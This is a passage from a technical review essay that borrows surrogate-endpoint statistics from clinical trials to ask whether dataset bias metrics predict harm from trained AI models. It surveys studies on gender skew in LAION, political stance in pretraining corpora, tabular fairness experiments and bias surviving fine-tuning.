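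PE isn't a true proportion, either, because it can be negative. In the made-up heart trial, a simple adjustment for suppression raises the estimated harm from 3.2 to about 4.6 extra deaths per 100 patients, which makes PE about −0.45. Molenberghs and colleagues show that PE combines the link between the endpoints in individual patients, the relative size of the treatment's effects on the two endpoints, and the ratio of the endpoints' spreads. A more precise instrument can change that ratio, and therefore PE, even if the treatment works exactly as before.

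### Associations between patients and between trials

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed separating two questions that PE runs together. One is whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes than others on the same treatment. The other is whether the size of a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts the size of its effect on the true endpoint. Their first answer to the question about effects was a ratio, the relative effect:

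RE = β / α

Here α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate. If a drug delays a cancer's growth by ten months and extends life by five months, RE is 0.5. A researcher could use that figure to predict the benefit of the next drug only if the ratio stays the same from trial to trial, and a single trial can't show whether it does.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, therefore turned to data from many trials. For patient j in trial i, the model is:

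S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

Z is 0 for control and 1 for treatment. The μ terms are the control group's averages in that trial, α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects there, and the ε terms are what remains of the differences between patients. Two measures follow:

R²_indiv = the squared correlation between ε_S and ε_T

R²_trial = 1 − Var(β_i | α_i, μ_Si) / Var(β_i)

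R²_indiv measures individual-level association, the link between the two endpoints among patients after allowing for trial and treatment. R²_trial measures trial-level association, the share of the variation across trials in the treatment's effect on the true endpoint that is predictable from its effect on the surrogate and the control group's surrogate average. A researcher who wants to skip measuring the true endpoint in the next trial needs a high R²_trial, which a high R²_indiv doesn't guarantee. In the made-up heart trial, suppression is associated with survival within each group, but the treatment increases both suppression and deaths.

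Research on AI datasets often reports a third quantity, item-level association, which is easy to mistake for either of these. It measures whether the concepts that are more skewed in one dataset are also more skewed in a model trained on it, as in Girrbach and colleagues' comparison of gender shares across words. It compares words such as "nurse" and "engineer", where individual-level association compares patients. Because the data stays the same throughout, the comparison can't show how the model's pictures of nurses would change if a developer removed half of the female nurses from the dataset. Only trial-level association, measured across many changes of dataset, bears directly on that question.

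Molenberghs and colleagues tested the same surrogate in ovarian and colorectal cancer. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies, and the true endpoint was overall survival. The ovarian data came from four trials with 1,194 patients, and the colorectal data from two trials with 736.

| | Ovarian cancer | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
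| R²_trial (95% interval) | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.97) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.72) |
| R²_indiv (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.90) | 0.57 (0.52 to 0.62) |
| PE (95% interval) | 1.34 (0.73 to 1.95) | 0.51 (−4.97 to 5.99) |

They judged that the surrogate had good potential in ovarian cancer but was not a good surrogate in colorectal cancer. The PE estimates would not have been enough to support these judgments, since one is above 1 and the other is very imprecise. For ovarian cancer, they also predicted the treatment's effect on survival in each group of patients, using the rest of the data. For the 274 patients in a Danish trial, the predicted effect was 0.17 and the observed effect was 0.14.

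Even the surrogate that passed has limited practical value. Ovarian cancer can take years to progress and then usually kills within months, so waiting for progression rather than death saves little time. Some of the agreement between the two endpoints is also automatic, because a death counts towards both.

A high R²_trial is hard to establish. Two or four trials are too few for a reliable regression, so Molenberghs and colleagues mostly treated each hospital as a small trial, and some hospitals contributed only two patients. The choice of unit could have affected the result, although it made little difference in one set of schizophrenia trials, where R²_trial was 0.56 with 138 units and 0.58 with 29. The treatments also have to be similar enough for the comparison to make sense, as they are when several related drugs are each tested against the same standard drug.

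### The surrogate threshold effect

R²_trial describes how well a surrogate predicts, but a doctor with a new drug also needs to know whether its effect on the surrogate is large enough. Burzykowski and Buyse introduced the surrogate threshold effect for this purpose in 2006. Hsiao and colleagues define it as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a meaningful effect on the true endpoint. For the surrogate paradox, the relevant threshold is the smallest effect on the surrogate that rules out harm with reasonable confidence.

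If a straight line relates the two effects across past trials, the threshold is the value of α at which the lower prediction limit reaches zero:

θ0 + θ1 α − 1.96 s = 0

θ0 and θ1 are the line's intercept and slope, and s is the standard error of the prediction for a new trial. With made-up values of 0 for the intercept, 0.8 for the slope and 0.2 for s, the threshold is 0.49. A drug that improves the surrogate by 0.3 would have a predicted benefit of 0.24, but harm would remain a real possibility. If s were 0.4, the threshold would rise to 0.98, and perhaps no available drug could reach it.

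A threshold like this would be convenient for an auditor. It could be, for example, the smallest cut in the rate of toxic pages that should lead anyone to expect less harm. But researchers can calculate it only from the pattern across many trials.

### Principal surrogacy

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin objected in 2002 to comparing treated and untreated patients who happen to have the same surrogate value. A patient whose beats stay irregular despite the drug is probably sicker than one whose beats are irregular without it. They proposed grouping patients by the surrogate values they would have under both treatments. S is a principal surrogate if treatment makes no difference to patients whose surrogate it would not change:

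P(T(1) | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(T(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s)

T(1) is the patient's outcome with treatment and T(0) the outcome without it, and likewise for S.

No patient both takes a drug and goes without it, so nobody can see who belongs in which group. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, explain that randomisation doesn't solve this. They therefore consider a range of possibilities consistent with the trial data and score the surrogate on the worst of them. The score shrinks towards zero if the data can't rule out a treatment that improves the surrogate but harms the patient.

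Principal surrogacy doesn't rule out the paradox either, as the made-up heart trial shows. Assume that the drug never causes extra beats in a patient who would otherwise have none. Then extra beats would be suppressed in 40% of patients with or without the drug, in 20% under neither treatment, and in 40% only with the drug. Suppose that 4% of the first group and 12% of the second die under either treatment. The surrogate then meets Frangakis and Rubin's condition. The totals still match the table if the third group dies at a rate of 6% without the drug and 14% with it, which means that all the extra deaths are among patients whose extra beats the drug suppressed.

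### Forecasting the paradox in a new study

Statisticians have derived conditions that rule out the paradox. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) points out that researchers checking these conditions in a finished study already know whether the paradox occurred there, because they measured the true endpoint. But they need to know whether it will occur in the next study, where nobody measures the true endpoint.

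Hsiao and colleagues approached this in 2025 with data from a single earlier study. They estimate how the average outcome depends on the surrogate in each treatment group, then generate many altered versions of those curves. For each version, they calculate the treatment effect implied by the surrogate values in the new study. The "resilience probability" is the share of versions in which that effect is harmful. Despite the name, a high value means the paradox is more likely.

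The user of this method has to choose how far the new curves may depart from the old ones, usually with little evidence. Hsiao and Parast's 2026 version uses the differences among several completed studies to estimate the likely departure. It still assumes that the new study's curves vary as the old ones did. A drug that acts by a new mechanism could break that assumption.

Some surrogates do remain accurate at new sites. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) studied a job training programme at four sites in California. They used the link between early and later employment at three sites to predict the programme's effects at the fourth, Riverside. They could estimate the effect on average employment over nine years from the first six quarters of employment data, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full results. They suggest building a library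 of which surrogates have matched which long-term outcomes across several studies. A similar library for dataset metrics would list the harm, the type of change and the kind of model for each entry.

### How the terms map onto training

| In medicine | In training |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A change of dataset, such as removing toxic pages |
| Trial | A matched pair of training runs that differ only in the dataset |
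| Patients in a trial | Runs from different seeds on each dataset |
| Surrogate endpoint | A dataset metric |
| True endpoint | Harm to people from the deployed model |

For each matched pair, α_i is the change in the metric and β_i is the change in harm. Many pairs would give a trial-level R² and a threshold effect, at least for the kinds of dataset change the pairs included. With one seed per dataset, a pair is like a trial with one patient in each group, and chance could explain the difference between the two models.

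Drenkow and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this form with an artificial mark on skin-lesion images, with the mark's utility score as the surrogate. But the outcome they measured was a loss of accuracy under test conditions, not harm to patients, and their results cover only changes to a mark they had added themselves.

A developer can train on both datasets with the same recipe and seed and see both results, which no doctor can do with a patient. Some randomness remains, because changing the dataset also changes the data used at each step. But developers are much closer than doctors to observing both of the outcomes that principal surrogacy compares.

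### A dataset metric is part of the treatment

The analogy fails because the two surrogates are measured at different times. A doctor measures a patient's blood pressure after giving the drug, so the reading reflects some of the drug's effect on that patient. An auditor can compute a dataset metric before any model exists. The metric describes the dataset, which is the treatment here, so it is more like a drug's dose than a blood pressure reading.

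A dataset metric can't have an individual-level association with harm, because all the models trained on one dataset share the same value of the metric, whatever their seeds. An item-level association can't replace it, because it compares concepts within a model. Of the measures that Buyse and colleagues proposed, only the trial-level one applies to dataset metrics.

Another consequence is that developers can improve the metric without affecting any model in the intended way, whereas a blood pressure drug has to act on the body before the reading falls. Suppose an auditor measures the share of women among images captioned "nurse". A developer could lower that share to 50% by deleting the word "nurse" from enough captions of women, without removing any pictures. If validation had covered only the removal of pictures, it would not show how this change affects a model.

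Prentice's condition also takes on a new meaning. With D for the dataset and M for its metric, it becomes:

P(harm | M, D) = P(harm | M)

Comparing two datasets with different metric values can't show whether the developer's choice of dataset still matters once an auditor knows the metric. Athey and colleagues state the general requirement that each treatment must be possible at every value of the surrogate. If women appear in 89% of the nurse pictures in one dataset and 50% in the other, an auditor who knows the share also knows which dataset the developer used, and no one can separate the effect of the share from the effects of the datasets' other differences.

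A proper test compares models trained on several datasets with the same metric value. For example, three developers could each bring the share of women among pictured nurses to 50%, one by removing pictures of female nurses, another by adding photographs of male nurses at work, and a third by adding generated pictures of men. If the resulting models did equal harm, the share of women would pass the test for these three kinds of change. Otherwise, an auditor who reported only that share would have left out something that matters, such as differences in pose, which Chakraborty and colleagues found between men and women in the same job.

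The more kinds of dataset changes a test allows, the more likely it is that two datasets with the same metric value will lead to different amounts of harm. A researcher can make the test easier by allowing only one kind of change, such as deleting pictures of women at random, but the result then applies to few real decisions, because developers usually change several things about a dataset at once.

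The third view allows auditors to use metrics that no one has validated. Prentice thought that tumour shrinkage was worth recording in cancer trials whether or not it qualified as a surrogate for survival. An auditor can likewise use an unvalidated metric to decide which images to inspect or which behaviours to test. The metric needs validation when the auditor tells a developer that a better number will mean less harm.

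## Do dataset statistics track what the trained model does?

Within a single dataset, statistics about the data often track the trained model's behaviour. In a large collection of captioned images, the words that mostly appear with pictures of women are largely the words that lead a model trained on it to draw women. Language models also tend to favour the policies that their training text favours. Fewer studies compare models trained on different datasets, and those that do find weaker and less consistent links between dataset statistics and model behaviour.

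### Gender in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues ran the largest test on image models. They used LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million images and no labels for gender or race. To add them, the team ran an object detector to draw a box around each person. They dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels became unreliable below that size, which left about 200 million. Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 boxes where these models agreed, and ran it on the whole collection.

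The classifier's gender labels mostly matched those of two people who labelled 648 images themselves. It never confused a man with a woman, although it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the people chose "unclear". Race was harder to label, for the people as well as the classifier. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 between the classifier and the people and only 0.65 between the two people.

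For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers computed the share of women among images with that word in the caption. They compared these shares with the behaviour of CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a text fits an image. For a category c, a set of pictures of women F and a set of pictures of men M, CLIP's bias is:

d(c) = (mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M) / standard deviation of the similarities

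A positive d(c) means that CLIP places the word closer to pictures of women. When the test pictures came from LAION-400M, a linear fit on the dataset shares explained 71% of the variation in d(c) between categories (R² = 0.71). With two other sets of test pictures, R² was 0.57 and 0.64. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

The team also generated up to 100 usable pictures per category with each of two versions of Stable Diffusion, and counted the women. R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

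Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that dataset statistics predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That percentage is the share of the variation in bias between words that the statistics explain, and it doesn't measure how biased the model is overall. R² doesn't depend on scale, so a model that doubled every skew in its data would score as well as one that copied the data exactly. Nobody could check CLIP for such doubling, because its bias is measured as a similarity score and the data's skew as a share of women, which are in different units.

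The link was weaker for a second list of 356 words, probably because it includes more adjectives, which often describe things other than people. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions pair the listed words with people who are not white. The study therefore doesn't show how far a model reproduces the audit's most alarming associations, which concern race. Among images captioned with crime words, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset, and the share who looked Black was about one and a half times as high.

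### Captions that resemble prompts

Some of the apparent mismatch between data and model comes from which training examples auditors count. Seshadri and colleagues compared training images with Stable Diffusion 1.4's output for 62 occupations. The generated images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images. More than half of the training captions stated a gender, which captions tend to do when the gender is unexpected, but the prompts never did. This apparent amplification of bias shrank as the researchers chose captions more like the prompts.

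| Training captions used | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same, without captions that state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording, and no stated gender | 4.35 |

Wording matters partly because one word can have several meanings. The random captions for "president" included the head of a local business association and a basketball team's president of operations, but the model mostly drew heads of state. A count over all the captions therefore includes kinds of people the model rarely draws for that prompt.

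The training data therefore predict the model's output better than a simple count suggests, provided that the auditor knows how users will phrase their requests. But the averages overstate how well the data predict it, because Seshadri and colleagues left out any occupation whose skew changed direction between the training images and the generated ones. An auditor's forecast would be furthest off for these occupations. In the simple count, one of them is "supervisor", with mostly women in the training images and mostly men in the generated ones.

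### Political stance in text corpora

The strongest correlation for language models concerns politics. In a study first posted in September 2025 and since revised, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models with public training data that don't overlap. They sampled between 200,000 and 500,000 documents from each pretraining corpus and used a language model to judge whether each document supported or opposed eight policies. With S documents in support and O opposed, a corpus's stance on a policy is:

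stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In The Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, 1,061 of the sampled documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it. The stance is therefore (1,061 − 313)/1,374, or 0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

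Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88 over seven comparisons. Five of the comparisons involved OLMo 3 at different stages of training, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Each correlation is based on only eight data points, so the uncertainty is large. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

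The corpora have almost the same political leaning, as the counts for two of them show, so the result is not good evidence that a corpus's leaning shapes the model's.

| Policy | RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | The Pile (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| More social welfare | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
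| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.997, and the average over all pairs of the four pretraining corpora is 0.96. As a result, Falcon 2's answers must match The Pile, which it never trained on, nearly as well as they match its own corpus. If one variable has correlations r₁ and r₂ with two others, the correlation between those two must lie within:

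r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The correlation is 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and The Pile, so the correlation between Falcon 2 and The Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91. The study would therefore have reported much the same number if it had compared Falcon 2 with The Pile instead of RefinedWeb.

An auditor choosing between RefinedWeb and The Pile could not have used the corpora's political stances to predict which would produce the more left-leaning model. The models did differ on migration, but the corpora's stances on it were too similar to have predicted that difference. Pythia, for example, leaned slightly towards restrictive migration policy, while its training corpus, The Pile, leans slightly against it. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish that altering the data would shift the model proportionally.

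### The amount of text in each language

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link between data and harmful output and found no clear one. The study had 23 language models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. The researchers then tested which other traits the models added more often than chance would explain. Twelve of the models, for instance, tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance. The researchers also asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

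For each language, the researchers compared the number of harmful links with the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The rank correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.63) when they counted each distinct link once, and 0.56 (p = 0.10) when they counted a link once for every model that produced it. Italian had 171 distinct harmful links, Arabic 157 and English 150, although English takes up far more of the web than either.

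This is weak evidence against dataset metrics in general. With ten languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Common Crawl is also only a stand-in for the models' training data, most of which the developers keep secret. The raters, all based in the UK, may have overlooked stereotypes that are familiar mainly to speakers of Hindi or Arabic. Above all, a language's share of the web measures the amount of text, not the content an auditor would want to know about. The result is still evidence against assuming that a model is safer in a language simply because it was trained on more text in that language.

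The 23 models also shared many stereotypes. A quarter of the harmful links appeared in at least half of the models, which Le Jeune and colleagues attribute to similar pretraining data and similar later training. If they are right, comparing these models would raise the same problem as in the political study, because the datasets may be too alike to explain why one model does better than another.

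### What a comparison across concepts leaves open

The studies of gender and politics measure item-level association, meaning association across words or policies within one dataset and one model. This helps an auditor decide which words to test, but choosing between datasets requires evidence of trial-level association.

A hypothetical example shows how much dataset statistics and model behavior can diverge. A developer replaces dataset A with dataset B, in which every gender skew is half as large, and trains a new model with the same recipe.

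| Share of women | Dataset A | Model A | Dataset B | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Journalist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Engineer | 10% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

In both cases a straight line from the data to the model fits perfectly, so R² is 1. Yet the better dataset produced exactly the same pictures. For word k in dataset i, the relationship is:

M_ik = a_i + b_i D_ik + e_ik

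D is the share of women in the data, M is the share in the model's output, and e is the error. A high R² within one dataset means that the errors are small compared with the differences between words. To forecast the effect of a new dataset, an auditor also needs the intercept a and slope b to stay the same, but here b doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. Girrbach and colleagues have only one dataset, so they can't check whether a and b change.

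Changing a dataset statistic might not change what the trained model does. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion generated no male nurses, even though men appeared in 11% of the training images of nurses. A developer who raised that figure to 15% might see no change in the output.

A common cause could also produce an item-level association. Nurses are mostly women in the real world, so they are probably mostly women in any large sample of web images. Girrbach and colleagues' results fit this possibility. The two versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, and not on LAION-400M. Yet the shares from LAION-400M predicted their output about as well as they predicted that of the CLIP models, which were trained on LAION-400M. This helps auditors who lack access to the exact training data, but it also means that a good prediction doesn't show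 that the audited dataset caused the skew, or that editing it would remove the skew.

### Experiments that change the dataset

Researchers who work with tables of records, such as loan applications or patient files, can train thousands of small models with little compute, so they can vary the dataset and check whether the model's behavior changes with it. They measure gaps between groups in predictions or accuracy. These gaps are not themselves harm to people, but developers need this comparison between dataset and model.

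In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) compared dataset metrics with model metrics. They trained four kinds of model on each of eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, drawn from five public datasets, and repeated this 50 times with new random splits, for a total of 1,600 evaluations. The dataset metrics were the difference and the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable labels. The model metrics applied the same formulas to the model's predictions.

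For models trained on a random 60% of the training data, dataset statistics and model behavior usually moved together. For the ratio, the correlation across repeats was significantly positive in 15 of the 32 combinations of data and model, with a maximum of 0.69. For models trained on all the training data, the correlation was significantly positive in only two combinations and significantly negative in five.

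Shome and colleagues explain that full training sets barely differ between repeats, which leaves little variation in the metric for the model's behavior to reflect. They also think that models trained on more data can overcome some of its bias. The study's design may be another cause of the negative correlations. Each repeat splits the same records into training and test sets, so when the gap is unusually wide in the training set, it is unusually narrow in the test set, on which the model makes its predictions.

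The relationship also did not hold when the number of features, the columns of information about each person, changed. Both dataset metrics use only the label and the group, so adding a column about someone's savings does not change them, but the model may use that column to treat the groups differently.

Random resampling makes only small changes to a dataset, whereas Rodrigues and Recamonde-Mendoza deliberately made large ones in *Bias Propagation in Health AI*. They trained models on the original, a heavily skewed and a balanced version of each of four health datasets. One of their four metrics is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which for a yes-or-no label is the absolute difference between the groups' rates of positive labels.

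| Dataset and version | Label gap by sex | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, original | 0.02 | 86% | 84% | 183,579 |
| Diabetes, skewed | 0.68 | 53% | 83% | 53,217 |
| Diabetes, balanced | 0.00 | 85% | 82% | 1,002 |
| Brain tumour, original | 0.06 | 86% | 86% | 670 |
| Brain tumour, skewed | 0.45 | 65% | 82% | 332 |
| Brain tumour, balanced | 0.12 | 82% | 83% | 93 |
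| Heart disease, original | 0.30 | 86% | 80% | 241 |
| Heart disease, skewed | 0.52 | 86% | 81% | 211 |
| Heart disease, balanced | 0.00 | 88% | 73% | 155 |
| Psychiatric (artificial), original | 0.20 | 81% | 95% | 5,280 |
| Psychiatric, skewed | 0.46 | 71% | 94% | 1,530 |
| Psychiatric, balanced | 0.00 | 80% | 94% | 3,114 |

The diabetes data give the clearest support for the metric. The researchers skewed them by removing 85% of the women without diabetes and 85% of the men with it, along with some other records, and accuracy for women fell sharply. A shortage of data can't explain the drop, because accuracy for women was far higher with the balanced version, which had about a fiftieth as many records.

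The other rows show a weaker link between dataset metrics and model accuracy. In the heart data, the label gap grew from 0.30 to 0.52, but the model did not become noticeably less accurate for women. In the psychiatric data, balancing brought the gap to zero, yet the trained model was 14 points less accurate for women than for men. An auditor who passed that dataset because of its perfect metrics would have missed the disparity. Skewing the diabetes data lowered accuracy more for people over 24, whom the researchers had classed as the advantaged group, than for younger people.

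Deleting records changes a group's share of the data and its label rate together. In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects. In some experiments they removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They tested the models on data without these changes and measured the gap between the groups in true positive rate, the share of real positives that the model finds.

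| Change to the training data | Gap, income data (gender) | Gap, chest X-rays (gender) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Remove 80% of the group | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Remove the whole group | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Flip 20% of the group's positive labels | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Flip all of the group's positive labels | 0.55 | 0.48 |

In the income data, mislabelling a fifth of the positives in the disadvantaged group did as much damage as leaving the group out. The disadvantaged group's share of the training data mattered little in most of the other datasets as well. In a set of skin-condition photographs, removing every image of the disadvantaged skin types widened the gap only from 0.09 to 0.11. This casts some doubt on the common explanation that melanoma detectors do worse on darker skin because the training data contain too few examples, although one dataset and one type of model aren't enough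 to settle the question.

Wrong labels didn't always have a large effect either. In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, flipping all the positive labels for the disadvantaged racial group left the gap about the same, because the model found fewer real positives in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues found that the effect of wrong labels depends heavily on proxies, columns that reveal which group a person belongs to. When they removed the strongest proxies for gender from the income data, wrong labels widened the gap much less. A metric for labels alone could therefore be the same for two datasets with quite different risks. The full version of the study, *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (2025), proposes a "Data Bias Profile" that records several of these signals, and reports that it helped predict the risk of discriminatory outcomes in a case study of popular fairness datasets.

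A group's share of the dataset is easy to count, but in these experiments it predicted little about the trained model until the group had almost disappeared from the data. Biased labels predicted much more, but they are harder to measure. Ceccon and colleagues knew which labels were wrong because they had flipped them. An auditor sees only that one group has fewer positive labels, and needs other evidence to tell whether the difference is real or comes from biased labels.

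Another approach is to learn from many datasets which features are associated with bias. In *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*, Dai, Kim and colleagues (2025) treated each dataset as one data point, so their design is closer to a trial-level comparison than any study of words or policies. They generated artificial datasets of 2,000 to 20,000 records and planted bias by marking regions of the data as disadvantaged groups. They then described each dataset with about 50 general features, such as how evenly the labels are spread and how much the classes overlap, and trained models to predict three bias scores from them. They could compute these features without specifying in advance which group might be harmed.

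Dai and colleagues conclude that such features can serve as indicators of bias risk that take little computation. Their supplementary analysis shows how an indicator can work for the wrong reason. The model predicted one score, group fairness, mainly from the average number of decision-tree branches that end in each class. They think this feature stands in for the number of classes, which strongly affects that score. When they removed it, the prediction error rose by only 1.2%, and the model relied instead on the entropy of the labels, which also tends to rise with the number of classes. An auditor who relied on that prediction could flag a dataset because it has ten possible labels instead of two, whether or not it disadvantages anyone.

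## Does bias in the data survive later training?

A company that wants software to sort job applications will probably download a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on applications from its own files. If fine-tuning overwrites the associations the model learned from web text, such as nurses with women and surgeons with men, an audit of that text predicts little about the finished tool. If those associations survive, the company could find no bias in its own files and still end up with a biased tool.

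Experiments since 2020 show that an association from earlier training tends to survive when the later data contain nothing that contradicts it, and usually fades when the later data do contradict it and the developer retrains the whole network. For most text classifiers, it is therefore better to audit the fine-tuning data than the pretraining data. In assistants, pretraining text still has a measurable effect after later training, but a count of the bad documents can be misleading about whether they make the assistant more or less harmful.

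### Fine-tuning text classifiers

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a developer could reduce a bias once and pass the benefit on to later models. One example was hate-speech detectors that flag harmless sentences, such as "I am a Muslim", because they mention a group. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on one set of posts while penalising it for relying on group names. They then replaced its final classification layer and fine-tuned it on a second set of posts without the penalty. If the second round erased the effects of the first, the penalty would not reduce the final model's bias.

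They scored each detector by how unevenly it raised false alarms:

D = Σ |FPR_z − FPR|

FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the detector flags, and FPR_z is the same share among sentences that mention group z. The sum is over the groups, and a lower score is better. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Final training data (first-round data) | No first round | First round without penalty | First round with penalty | No first round, penalty in the final one |
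|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the Gab posts (the other half) | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab (Stormfront) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront (Gab) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

When both rounds used Gab posts, the benefit of the penalty clearly carried over. When one round used Gab posts and the other used Stormfront posts, most of the improvement came from the extra round of training, and the penalty added less than the scores varied from run to run. A first round designed to reduce gender bias did not help a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The model's advantage on stereotyped sentences over unstereotyped ones was 8.0 points without that round and 9.3 points with it. Jin and colleagues changed a fine-tuning step in all these tests, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer edited the pretraining text.

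Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the bias transfer hypothesis and found little support for it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks, predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and spotting toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the pretrained model's representations of words, used an algorithm to subtract the part of those representations associated with gender, or replaced the model with an untrained network.

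They needed two kinds of bias score. An intrinsic measure comes from a model's internal representations or word probabilities, such as how much more likely the model finds "she is a nurse" than "he is a nurse". A task measure comes from the model's performance on a task. For occupation y, theirs was:

TPB_y = TPR_y,she / TPR_y,he

TPR_y,she is the share of biographies of women in occupation y that the model classifies correctly, with gender inferred from the original pronouns. A ratio below 1 means the model misclassifies a larger share of the women than of the men.

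The gender-removing algorithm reduced the intrinsic measure but barely changed the task measure. However strongly the researchers applied it, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. After fine-tuning, even the untrained network had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pretrained model (correlation 0.93). For the toxicity task, the correlation was 0.64.

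In a regression across occupations and altered models, the task ratio was more closely associated with the fine-tuning data than with the intrinsic measure. Reducing the intrinsic measure by as much as the algorithm did for nurses was associated with a 0.5% change in the task ratio, compared with 6.5% for a 10% increase in the share of women among an occupation's biographies. The gap was narrower in the toxicity task, where a large rise in the pretrained model's negative sentiment about a group was associated with a 3.7% rise in false alarms, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data.

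In the unaltered model, the intrinsic and task measures correlated at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to stereotypes that appear in both the web text used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning.

Steed and colleagues tested the share of women in the fine-tuning biographies as a dataset metric by balancing the pronouns within each occupation and fine-tuning again. The pattern of bias hardly changed, and its correlation with the original pattern was 0.94. The regression had compared occupations with one another, and this item-level association did not predict the effect of editing the data.

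Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the tests with another pretrained model, BERT. Balancing the pronouns again did nothing, probably because other words in a biography also reveal gender. When they deleted from the biographies the 75 words that BERT represents as most similar to "he" or "she", bias fell for every occupation. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that the damage done by biased labels depends on proxies, and suggests that auditors of fine-tuning text should look for proxy words as well as count men and women.

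In the toxicity task, however, pretraining clearly had an effect. Steed and colleagues removed all comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people from the fine-tuning data, so it no longer contained any association between those groups and toxicity. The pretrained model still kept almost the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93), while a network trained on the same data without pretraining lost it (0.09). The surviving bias most plausibly comes from insulting uses of words like "gay" in the pretraining text. A company that deleted every comment mentioning these groups from its fine-tuning data and then audited that data would find no problem, but its model would still flag harmless comments about gay people.

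Neither study compared models pretrained on different corpora. Adding noise to a model, or skipping pretraining altogether, is a crude substitute for pretraining it on cleaner text. The two studies are good evidence about the influence of fine-tuning data, but they don't show how much a better pretraining corpus would help.

### Planted cues in image classifiers

Researchers in computer vision did vary the earlier dataset. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a model on the result. They then fine-tuned it for other tasks, using pictures without the square. To see whether the model still reacted to the cue, they added the square to test pictures and measured how often it spoiled a correct answer:

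P( C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y )

C(x) is the model's answer for picture x, y is the right answer, and T(x) is the picture with the square added.

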